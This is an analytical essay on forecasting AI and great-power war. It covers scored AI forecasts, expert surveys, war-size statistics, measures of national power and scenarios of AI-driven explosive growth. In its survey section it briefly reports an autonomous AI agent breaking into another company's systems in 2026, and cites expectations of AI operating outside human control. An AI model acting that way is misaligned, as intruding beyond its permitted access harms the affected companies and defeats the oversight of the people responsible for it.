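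Supporters might reply that the story's dates depended on how fast AI improved. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had improved at about 65% of the speed in the story, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026 become 20, so China would turn to nationalisation in December 2026. The theft of the American model would move from February to September 2027. This adjustment is reasonable for testing whether states respond to a given level of AI as they do in the story. The original date is still wrong, however, and slower progress would not explain it if China still has competing AI companies in late 2027.

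Kokotajlo and colleagues also forecast that, under American chip controls, China would hold about 12% of the world's computing power for AI in mid-2026, through smuggling, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. They expected its models to be about six months behind American ones. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) puts the leading Chinese models three to six months behind, and Metaculus forecasters expected an even smaller gap at the start of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues were therefore close, though a little too favourable to the United States.

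It is much weaker evidence of whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Washington also kept changing them. According to Dubach, the Trump administration scrapped a broad rule on chip exports in May 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. But the government has since tightened controls. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Dubach could fairly write in August that Aschenbrenner had been wrong to expect tighter controls, but by December, whether his forecast looked right depended on which month it was judged against.

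The new rule has already prompted a forecast that outsiders can check. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast will be wrong if Moonshot loses that computing power and still releases a major model every six months.

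Realists who think in terms of relative power can easily explain the November rule, but not the decision to sell a rival better chips for a share of the revenue. Scholars who stress domestic politics can explain that decision by pointing to Nvidia's interest in the sales. Some realists might answer that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. With that addition, their theory can explain both decisions, so a chip buyer in 2025 could not have used it to know which to expect.

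Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fade as companies kept their best methods secret. The two-year scorecard, whose author used AI for much of the research and runs a website that tracks these forecasts, lists this as Aschenbrenner's one clear error. The error is especially important because his case for a government project relied on secrecy giving the United States a long lead. One commenter thought the verdict too harsh, since the best models are still closed and investors are paying heavily for them. But a lead of a few months gives a government little time to use it.

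The forecast that a model's weights will be stolen will be hard to score even after its date has passed, because neither the thief nor the victim may want to disclose the theft. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes it possible to copy a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading American AI companies as almost certainly penetrated by Chinese intelligence already. Rivals can also gain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Judges would need to decide before February whether distillation counts as theft.

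### Surveys to score in the 2030s

In 2025 and 2026, three American organisations asked much larger groups about the coming decade. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from its own members. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, report that more than 80% expected weak global coordination of AI rules in 2035. 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54% expected that dozens would. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale.

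The split depended heavily on age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected a few actors to stay in control, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Among respondents aged 35 to 64, 57% expected concentration, which reverses the overall result. The oldest group made up 41% of those who gave their age, so the majority for diffusion may reflect CFR's membership more than expert opinion.

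These answers won't be easy to score in 2035. Respondents moved a slider from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens), and someone who chose 70 might have meant a 70% chance of dozens or a firm belief in about fifteen. If eight companies can build the most advanced models in 2035, both sides could claim they were right. CFR could still fix this by publishing a cut-off number of actors now and a rule for how close to the best model an actor's own model must be to count.

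The survey also produced conditional forecasts. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make global rules more coherent, and more than 70% thought a binding treaty would. In their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal write that most respondents thought an accident was the most likely trigger for change. That goes further than the answers do, because people can believe an accident would lead to better rules without thinking one is likely.

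The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries between 14 November and 5 December 2025. Its *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) reports that 63% expected the world to be worse off in 2036 than it was when they answered. Nobody will be able to score this forecast, because respondents had no agreed measure of "worse off". If poverty fell but wars increased, optimists and pessimists could both claim to be right. The figure is more useful as a record of mood, and it had barely changed from the year before.

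The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including retired generals, former White House officials and people now serving in the US government. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable.

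The respondents were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but this forecast can't be scored without a definition of "outside human control". The survey closed on 15 July 2026, and later that month an autonomous AI agent broke into another company's systems in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Some people would say that this incident fulfilled the forecast, while others would wait for an AI that nobody can switch off.

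Aschenbrenner thought a government project would follow once officials believed that AGI was near and had seen something frightening. If the 111 people in the IST survey are typical of senior officials, that belief is already common in Washington. The break-in resembles the kind of frightening event he had in mind. So far, the main response has been an accord that companies are free to leave.

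## Whether war is declining, and the statistics of war size

A forecast about AI and great-power war needs an estimate of how likely such a war would be without AI. No war has involved most of the great powers since 1945. Base rates from earlier centuries are too high if states have become permanently more peaceful, but they may still apply if the peace has been partly luck.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a lasting change. He argued that almost every kind of violence, from homicide to war between states, had declined over the centuries, though with large interruptions. For war, he looked at how often great powers fought, how long their wars lasted and what share of the population died. He attributed the decline to trade, strong states that punish violence, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers,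 and more use of reason in public life. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, notes that Pinker's evidence on war is mostly line graphs. These can't show whether a decline is larger than chance would produce, which is unusually hard to judge for wars.

### How large wars become

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described two patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. Wars began at random but at a steady average rate, so a long quiet spell made the next war neither more nor less likely. Their sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but account for most of the total.

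Richardson thought this distribution was a power law. Above a threshold *m*, the chance that a war exceeds size *x* is (*x*/*m*) to the power −(*α* − 1), where *α* measures how quickly larger wars become rarer. Human heights do not follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, calculates that if Americans' heights did, with the present average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 cm tall.

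Clauset fitted the formula to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated *α* at 1.53 and the threshold *m* at 7,061 battle deaths. A war that reaches the threshold then has a chance of 10 to the power −0.53, or about 30%, of reaching ten times that size, and a 2.6% chance of reaching a thousand times that size, about 7 million deaths. Since 51 wars passed the threshold, the formula implies 1.3 wars with at least 7 million deaths, and there were two, the world wars. The estimate of *α* could easily be 0.07 too high or too low, which would put the 2.6% between 1.6% and 4.2%.

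The formula also implies that a war with 700,000 deaths is as likely to grow tenfold as one with 7,000. Scholars have no settled explanation of why the figures don't show governments becoming less willing to fight as losses mount. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller suggested an explanation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. If two evenly matched sides gain and lose ground at random and people die in every exchange, most contests end quickly, but a few turn into very long stalemates, as the First World War did.

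The average size of past wars is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next one. With *α* at 1.53, wars in each tenfold band of size are about 30% as common as those in the band below but ten times as deadly, so they cause about three times as many deaths in total. Under the formula, the average never settles and keeps rising as larger wars occur. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, adds 175,000 to the average of Clauset's 95 wars, although about three-quarters of those wars killed fewer than 27,000 soldiers. An analyst in 1913 would have calculated a far lower average.

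War deaths do have a limit, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this limit to calculate a finite average from 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years. They included civil wars, civilian deaths and mass killings by dictators, and scaled deaths to today's population. Conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average in the data, but they estimated the true average at 36.9 million. The record probably understates the danger, since it doesn't include the worst possible war, but their estimate depends on extending a curve well beyond anything that has happened.

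### How long the peace would have to last

Clauset counted a war as large if at least 26,625 soldiers died. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly assigned them sizes drawn at random from the whole list. In 62% of these simulated histories, some 64-year period was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

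This test makes luck look more plausible, because the quiet stretch could fall anywhere in the 181 years. If the 24 large wars had started at random times, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the final 64 years would be about 10%. By that measure, luck is a less plausible explanation but still a possible one. The 10% is probably too low, because people chose to start the period around 1940 knowing how violent the previous decades had been.

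Clauset also simulated future wars. If large wars kept starting only every 12.8 years, the pattern would have to last about another 100 years before the probability of it arising by chance fell below 5%. With no large wars at all after 2003, that probability would fall below 5% only a few decades sooner. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) object in *On the Decline of War* that the 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and that a peace that would be convincing after 100 years is already fairly good evidence after 50.

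Cirillo and Taleb also thought it was too early to tell. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one. Spagat and van Weezel point out that Cirillo and Taleb have not let other researchers examine their data. They also argue that a single test covering 2,000 years could miss a recent change. If someone tosses a fair coin 500 times, then switches to a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and tosses it 65 times, the 565 results together will usually look fair.

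Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019) for wars that draw in most of the great powers. These had happened about once every 50 years, which is a 2% chance per year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%. It falls to 5% only after about 150 years, so the current peace would have to last until about 2095 to be that unlikely.

Pinker had calculated a far smaller probability. Based on the years from 1495 to 1945, he put the chance of a 65-year period with only one great-power war (the Korean War) at one in a thousand. The estimates differ mostly because the two men counted different kinds of war. Pinker's figure covers any war with great powers on both sides, which used to be much more common than a war among most of the great powers.

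Pinker's category is better for a forecast about the United States and China, since they could fight over Taiwan without most other great powers joining in. Braumoeller accepted that wars between great powers had become rarer, but said this was partly because most great powers belonged to the same alliance. China is outside that alliance, so this reason for peace doesn't apply to it.

Braumoeller also separated how often states start fighting from how far the fighting grows. To measure how often they start, he counted cases in which one state used force and the other hit back, and divided them by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. That rate rose gradually for most of two centuries, then fell by more than half when the Cold War ended. He found no change since 1815 in how far the fighting grows. He compared starting a war to drawing a card from a deck of 96 in which most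 cards are small wars but two are the world wars.

### A possible change around 1950

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the Oslo researchers Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found more evidence of a decline. They modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths, not only its extreme end, and searched for the year in which it was most likely to have changed instead of choosing one in advance. The best candidate was 1950. Clauset had tested only 1945, as Cunen points out in an interview published by PRIO. Moving the break to 1950 puts the Korean War, one of the largest wars since 1945, in the earlier, more violent period.

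Nygård told Science Norway that the wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. If that compares totals or averages, it mostly reflects the two world wars. The date of any change is also uncertain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) gives 1950 as the best estimate but treats 1939 and 1965 as likely too, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that other searches have found the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. There have been too few large wars to show clearly when a change happened, or to rule out that there was none.

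The list of wars that most of these scholars use, from the Correlates of War project, is part of the trouble. For the years before 1920, it includes a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) notes that the list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and that China appears peaceful until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look calmer than it was and hide any later decline.

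Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Until 1950, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year, which implies about 82 over the next 61 years. There were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the old rate implies about 40 and there were 28, which would have a probability of about 3% if that rate had continued. They found no good evidence of a slowdown in the deadliest quarter of wars, but their method would probably have missed one because there were so few cases.

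The decline is thus best established for small wars, while a war between the United States and China could be one of the largest. But a decline in small wars is still relevant to forecasting such a war, because if fewer wars start and each is as likely to grow as before, there should be fewer huge ones. Under that assumption, a fall from 82 wars to 49 would cut the expected number of huge wars by 40%.

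Spagat and colleagues also suggest why 1950 might have been a turning point. In Korea, the North tried to conquer the South, then American-led forces tried to conquer the North, and both failed, with terrible loss of life. They argue that the superpowers learned from this to avoid bold attempts to change borders and to keep their wars limited. If they are right, the peace depends partly on leaders remembering that lesson, and that is hard to include in a base rate.

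### Deaths per person

Much of the disagreement comes from whether to divide war deaths by world population. The First World War killed 499 soldiers for every 100,000 people alive, according to Spagat and van Weezel. To match that rate today, a war would have to kill about 41 million soldiers. Because the world's population has grown, dividing by it makes old wars look larger relative to recent ones.

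Spagat and van Weezel combined wars between states with civil wars and compared those before and after 1950. When they measured size by deaths per person, the later wars were, across a wide range of sizes, smaller than chance could easily explain. Without the adjustment for population, they did not get a similar result. They also could not show that wars on the scale of the First World War had become less likely. Two of the 362 wars up to 1945 were at least that deadly per person. If the odds had stayed the same, the chance of none among the next 212 wars would be 31%.

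Clauset objects that dividing battle deaths by world population assumes that everyone contributes equally to violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Braumoeller thought the per-capita figure suited questions about public health, but not questions about how warlike states are. Both criticisms seem right for forecasting war. The per-capita figure measures an average person's risk of dying in battle, but an official who wants to know whether two particular states will fight needs to know how often such states start wars, which has little to do with population growth elsewhere.

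Better medicine causes a similar problem. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that surgeons now save many soldiers who would once have died, so deaths may fall even when fighting does not. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving these lives is part of the decline. That is fair if one cares about the harm to people, but a fall in deaths due to better medicine is not evidence that governments have become less willing to fight.

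### Conflicts in 2025

In July 2020, Reiter wrote that, for the first time since before Napoleon, the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. He thought Pinker might have been right that war was declining, but had said so too early. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war that September, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

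Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) has since reported 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, a record in figures that go back to 1946. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year. Eight conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023, including those between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992.

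Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 deaths, about 62% of all battle deaths. Massacres and other deliberate attacks on civilians killed around 76,500 people, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same programme as Semafor but gives a total of more than 255,000.

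These figures count against a steady decline in war, but they are weaker evidence about peace between great powers. Several of the eight conflicts between states were short, and none was between two great powers. The war in Ukraine is well above Clauset's threshold for a large war, but such wars began about every 13 years even in the calmer period after 1940. Organised violence killed about 3 in every 100,000 people worldwide in 2025, whereas the Second World War killed 781 per 100,000 in battle alone, over six years.

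### Forecasting peace between the great powers

The long peace is still evidence that war has become less likely, and a forecaster can work out how much it should count. Suppose it is equally likely at first that wars among most of the great powers still have a 2% chance of starting each year, or that the chance fell to 0.5% after 1945. The 81 years of peace since then had a 19% chance under the first possibility and a 67% chance under the second. The forecaster should now be about 77% confident that the chance fell.

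The chance of such a war in the next ten years is 18% at the old rate and 5% at the new one, so the combined forecast is about 8%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the old rate still holds, even though the forecaster thinks this is less likely than a decline. Someone who assumes that war has declined and uses 5% leaves out a large part of the risk.

This calculation assumes the risk is the same every year. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts also follow a power law, including the gaps between conflicts involving the same two states. Conflicts would then come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. If that holds for the United States and China, a forecaster should raise the estimate sharply after a first armed clash instead of going back to the long-run average.

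The apparent stability in the size and frequency of wars over two centuries does not show that new technology, including AI, makes little difference to war. Clauset finds this stability a mystery, because weapons, trade, medicine and communications all changed enormously over the same period. But his test would need another century to confirm the present peace, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of railways, aircraft or nuclear weapons. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out, for example if nuclear weapons deterred some wars while other inventions made the rest deadlier.

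Older data suggest that at least one change did matter. Braumoeller cited Lars-Erik Cederman's finding that wars between major powers became deadlier after the Napoleonic Wars. Cederman attributed this to mass armies, and some historians attribute it to railways. Most of the studies described here use data that begin around then or later, so they can't detect the shift. Cirillo and Taleb add that a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia, whereas a modern war could in principle kill almost everyone. AI might also make wars larger without making them more frequent, and a forecast based on how often wars start would not reflect that danger.

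If AI doubled the yearly chance of a great-power war from 1% to 2%, the chance of 30 years of peace would fall from 74% to 55%. Peace would still be the more likely outcome, so a government relying on war statistics probably still couldn't tell in the 2050s whether AI had made war more likely.

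## How fast national power has shifted, and how fast AI could shift it

A base rate for war gives much the same forecast every year, but power transition theorists expect the risk to rise as a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. To use their theory, a forecaster has to know how strong each state is and how quickly the gap is closing. Scholars disagree about how to measure strength, and AI could make the gap close or widen much faster than before.

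### Measuring a state's power

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project publishes for every state since 1816. According to the project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population.

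The index suits an age of steel and mass armies, and it gives some odd results for later periods. It ranks the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and China above the United States since the mid-1990s. In 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States 0.14. Most of that gap comes from steel. China made 47% of the world's steel that year and the United States 6%. Because the index averages six measures, this 41-point difference accounts for almost 0.07 of China's 0.08 lead.

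Each part counts for a sixth of the score, so a single error can also change the total a lot. Correlates of War once listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million, which raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in "The Power of Nations" (2018) that totals like these count a country's resources but leave out what it costs to feed, police and protect its people. He proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars, and Beckley's measure puts Britain ahead. He found that it matched the outcomes of past wars and disputes better than GDP or CINC did. The formula is crude, however. It equals GDP squared divided by population, and there is no obvious reason why power should follow exactly that rule.

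The table compares China with the United States on these measures, using World Bank figures for GDP. Purchasing-power figures adjust for the lower prices of many things in China.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2012 | About 155% | Yes |
| GDP at purchasing power, 2024 | About 130% | Yes |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2024 | About 64% | No |
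| Beckley's measure at purchasing power, 2024 | About 40% | No |
| Beckley's measure at market exchange rates, 2024 | About 10% | No |

In power transition theory, parity starts when a challenger reaches 80% of the leading state's power. Depending on the measure, China either passed that point decades ago or is nowhere near it. Beckley thinks the American lead is still large, while Lind (2024) argued in "Back to Bipolarity" that China's rise has already produced a world of two leading powers. The choice of measure has also affected tests of the theory. A.F.K. Organski, the theory's founder, and Jacek Kugler used gross national product in their 1980 study. When Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the study in 1988 with a five-part measure, they got significantly different results.

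Newer indices, such as the one from the Pardee Institute at the University of Denver, also count nuclear weapons, technology, diplomatic networks and alliances. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) applies its own measure, which has several dimensions, to 29 scenarios of the future. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s, almost half a century later than it did on CINC.

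Neither CINC nor Beckley's measure counts computing power or AI models. Data centres affect CINC only through the energy they use, and GDP only through what people spend on them. A scholar could add AI computing power to CINC as a seventh component, giving China 12% of the world total, as Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast for mid-2026, and the United States 70%. If the other six components kept their 2012 scores, the United States would rise to 0.22 and China would fall to 0.20. This would reverse their ranking, but nobody knows how much weight the new component deserves.

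### Germany, the Soviet Union and China

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Germany's output was 72% of Britain's in 1870 and 106% in 1913. If the ratio rose steadily, Germany passed 80% in about 1882 and drew level in about 1907. Measured by steel production, Germany overtook Britain in the 1890s, and by 1913 it was making 17.6 million tonnes a year against Britain's 7.7 million. War came near parity, as the theory implies, but about 32 years after Germany passed 80%. A British official who knew the theory in 1882 would have had good reason to worry about war but could not have used the theory to predict when it would start.

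The Soviet collapse was much faster. On Maddison's figures, Soviet output was about 34% of American output in 1990, and Russia's alone was 9% in 1998, so Moscow's share relative to Washington's halved roughly every four years. Part of this fall was almost immediate, because the other 14 republics left in 1991 with more than 40% of the economy. Russia's own output then shrank by about two-fifths. But this was a decline, and it moved the two states away from parity. Building an economy has always taken decades, even though a state can break up in months.

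China has risen faster than any other large country so far. Its GDP at market exchange rates went from about 7% of America's in 1980 to 75% in 2021, doubling in relative terms about every 12 years. On that trend, it would have reached 80% in about 2022. Instead the ratio fell to 64% by 2024, even though China's economy was still growing faster than America's after inflation. The ratio fell because prices rose more in the United States and China's currency lost value against the dollar. Over a few years, changes in prices and exchange rates can affect the ratio more than differences in growth do.

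### The arithmetic of overtaking

If one economy grows at a rate *g* and another at a lower rate *h*, the ratio of the first to the second doubles in ln 2/(ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)) years. For much of the period after 1980, China grew at about 9% a year and America at about 3%. At those rates, the ratio doubles in 0.693/(0.0862 − 0.0296), or about 12 years. If one economy grew at 30% and the other at 2%, it would double in 0.693/(0.2624 − 0.0198), or under 3 years.

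The same method shows how long two states would spend near parity, with the challenger at between 80% and 120% of the leader's power.

| Growth of the challenger and the leader | Relative size doubles in | Time from 80% to 120% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% and 1.9% (Germany and Britain, 1870–1913) | 78 years | 45 years |
| 9% and 3% | 12 years | 7 years |
| 30% and 2% | 2.9 years | 20 months |

If AI raised growth to 30% in China and the United States at the same time, their relative size would not change, but it would if one started earlier. Suppose American growth jumped from 2% to 30% while China stayed at 2%, and China later made the same jump. With a delay of six months, China's economy would fall from 64% of America's to 57%. With a delay of two years, it would fall to 39%. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but what matters more is how far China lags in widespread use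 by firms and armies. That lag could be longer because China has fewer advanced chips.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known estimate of how often such shifts lead to war comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war.

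Even if the cases were well chosen and independent, 16 would be too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to Allison's own book, called "Seven Straw Men", raises the objection that the data set is too small.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that Allison's team wanted every case since 1500 and relied on leading historians to identify them. The team admits there are no agreed measures of national power, so it had no numerical test for which states were rising or ruling. Historians are also more likely to write about a rivalry if it led to war, which could inflate the 75%. Sweden is on the list as a challenger to the Hapsburgs in the 1630s. It had tripled its army to 45,000 men and taken most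 of the ports on the southern Baltic coast, but it is hard to believe it had 80% of Hapsburg strength.

Allison's count of wars has also changed. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, points out that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases from 2012 to 2014, then 12 in 16. One peaceful case later replaced another. Allison's project also published 14 further candidates, seven of which led to war. Adding them all would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. Students and faculty at New York University later repeated the project with the same method and literature. They found 21 cases, according to NYU GSAS's *harvard v nyu*, then set aside three dynastic and religious rivalries because such rivalries have little bearing on the United States and China.

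The dates of the peaceful cases matter most for a forecast about two nuclear powers. Two of the four, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s, are the only cases since 1945. War broke out in 12 of the 14 cases before nuclear weapons and in neither of the two since. If the true rate of war were still 75%, the chance of two peaceful outcomes in a row would be about 6%. This suggests the old rate is too high for today, but two cases are too few to estimate the new one.

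Power transition theorists don't have to defend Allison's list, because they also consider whether the rising state is satisfied with the existing order, which he leaves out. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war. In DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, the political scientist Jack Levy considers this a problem for Allison but not for power transition theory, because the United States was arguably satisfied with the order and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. But Levy concedes that researchers rarely include satisfaction in their tests and have not agreed on how to measure it. They have tried using the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rates governments pay.

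### How AI could produce 30% growth

No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for long. The economists and researchers who think AI could make this possible start from a standard model of growth, in which doubling the number of workers, machines and buildings doubles output. A country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so growth stays slow. In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe what would follow if AI could do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, and so on.

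In one version of this loop, if AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models helps build a better one, and the same systems can then speed up work on chips, energy and weapons. Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Shane Legg describe a related path that doesn't need cleverer models. According to a Chinese-language news article, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), their report describes a scenario in which 1,000 copies of a human-level AI grow tenfold in number every year. After five years there would be 100 million, thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people and sharing knowledge. The researchers regard such a group as superintelligent, though they list six obstacles that could slow this down.

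In the other version, robots that can build and staff new robot factories would remove the limit on physical labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). The speed of this growth would depend on details that nobody can measure yet. Suppose robot factories could copy everything in them, including the robots, every two years. If they did nothing else, they would grow by 41% a year. If half their output went to consumers and the army, growth would fall to 19%. If the machines also wore out after seven years on average, it would fall to about 3%, no faster than an ordinary economy.

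There is more evidence about automated research than about robot factories, but that evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

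A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to. By self-improvement he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that does this alone. Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so AI could be doing a lot of the work without speeding up overall progress. Still, the October report contained measurements, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

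A direct test found that AI was still weak at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result covers only one technique, and forecasters have badly underestimated AI so far, so it would be unwise to assume that the figure will stay low.

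### Why the change could be slow

Partial automation speeds up work less than people often expect. Suppose AI did 80% of the work on a research project a hundred times faster, while people did the rest at the old speed. The project would take 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 21%, of the original time, making it less than five times faster. For 30% growth, AI would have to speed up almost everything, including building power stations and chip factories, which takes years, and testing weapons and medicines.

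There are also historical reasons to expect a delay between an invention and its effect on power. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied electricity, which they consider the best parallel to AI because both have uses almost everywhere. Engineers developed the key machines, the dynamo and the steam turbine generator, in the 1870s and 1880s. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and armies and navies kept finding new uses for it through the 1920s and 1930s. Factories were also slow to benefit, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came only when owners rebuilt their plants so each machine had its own motor.

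Ding and Dafoe argue that armies benefit most from technologies like this if they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Some scholars had instead expected such technologies to spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so narrow the gap between armies. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio signals in combat, but its electrical industry was too small to build on that lead. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model will matter less than having the firms, engineers and power grid to put models to use.

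Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that progress in AI methods is distinct from the development of useful products, and that both are distinct from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast while adoption takes decades, because firms must change how they work, regulators must approve risky uses, and everyone has to learn from mistakes. They note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but so rarely that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

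But electricity may be a poor guide to the speed of AI adoption. Electric motors had to be manufactured, shipped and wired in, while a new AI model can reach every existing customer on the day of its release. More importantly, part of the delay disappears if AI agents can do the planning, retraining and rebuilding that adoption requires, which electric motors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the slow part is often getting people to trust the new system and give up control to it. Armies have particularly good reasons to be careful about both.

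A forecaster who finds both sides plausible might give a 10% chance that 30% growth begins within 15 years in one major power but not the other. A gradual shift in power would still be by far the most likely outcome, but that 10% would account for most of the chance of a shift too fast for governments to adapt to.

### If a transition took three years

China's economy would have to grow about 26% a year to go from 64% to 120% of American GDP in three years, if the United States grew at 2%. Power transition theory would still imply that such a transition is dangerous if China is dissatisfied, but it would be little help in predicting when or how war might start. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it caught up. In 1980 he and Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards, and some later research supported his original view. Levy, in his contribution to DiCicco and colleagues,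 considers the question open. This uncertainty did little harm when the period near parity lasted decades, because officials had time to watch for other signs. If that period lasted less than two years, they would need to know whether the danger was greatest at the beginning or the end.

A three-year transition could also begin and end before scholars had any figures for it, because the current edition of CINC stops at 2022. Governments would have estimates sooner, though rivals may hide their best AI systems from them.

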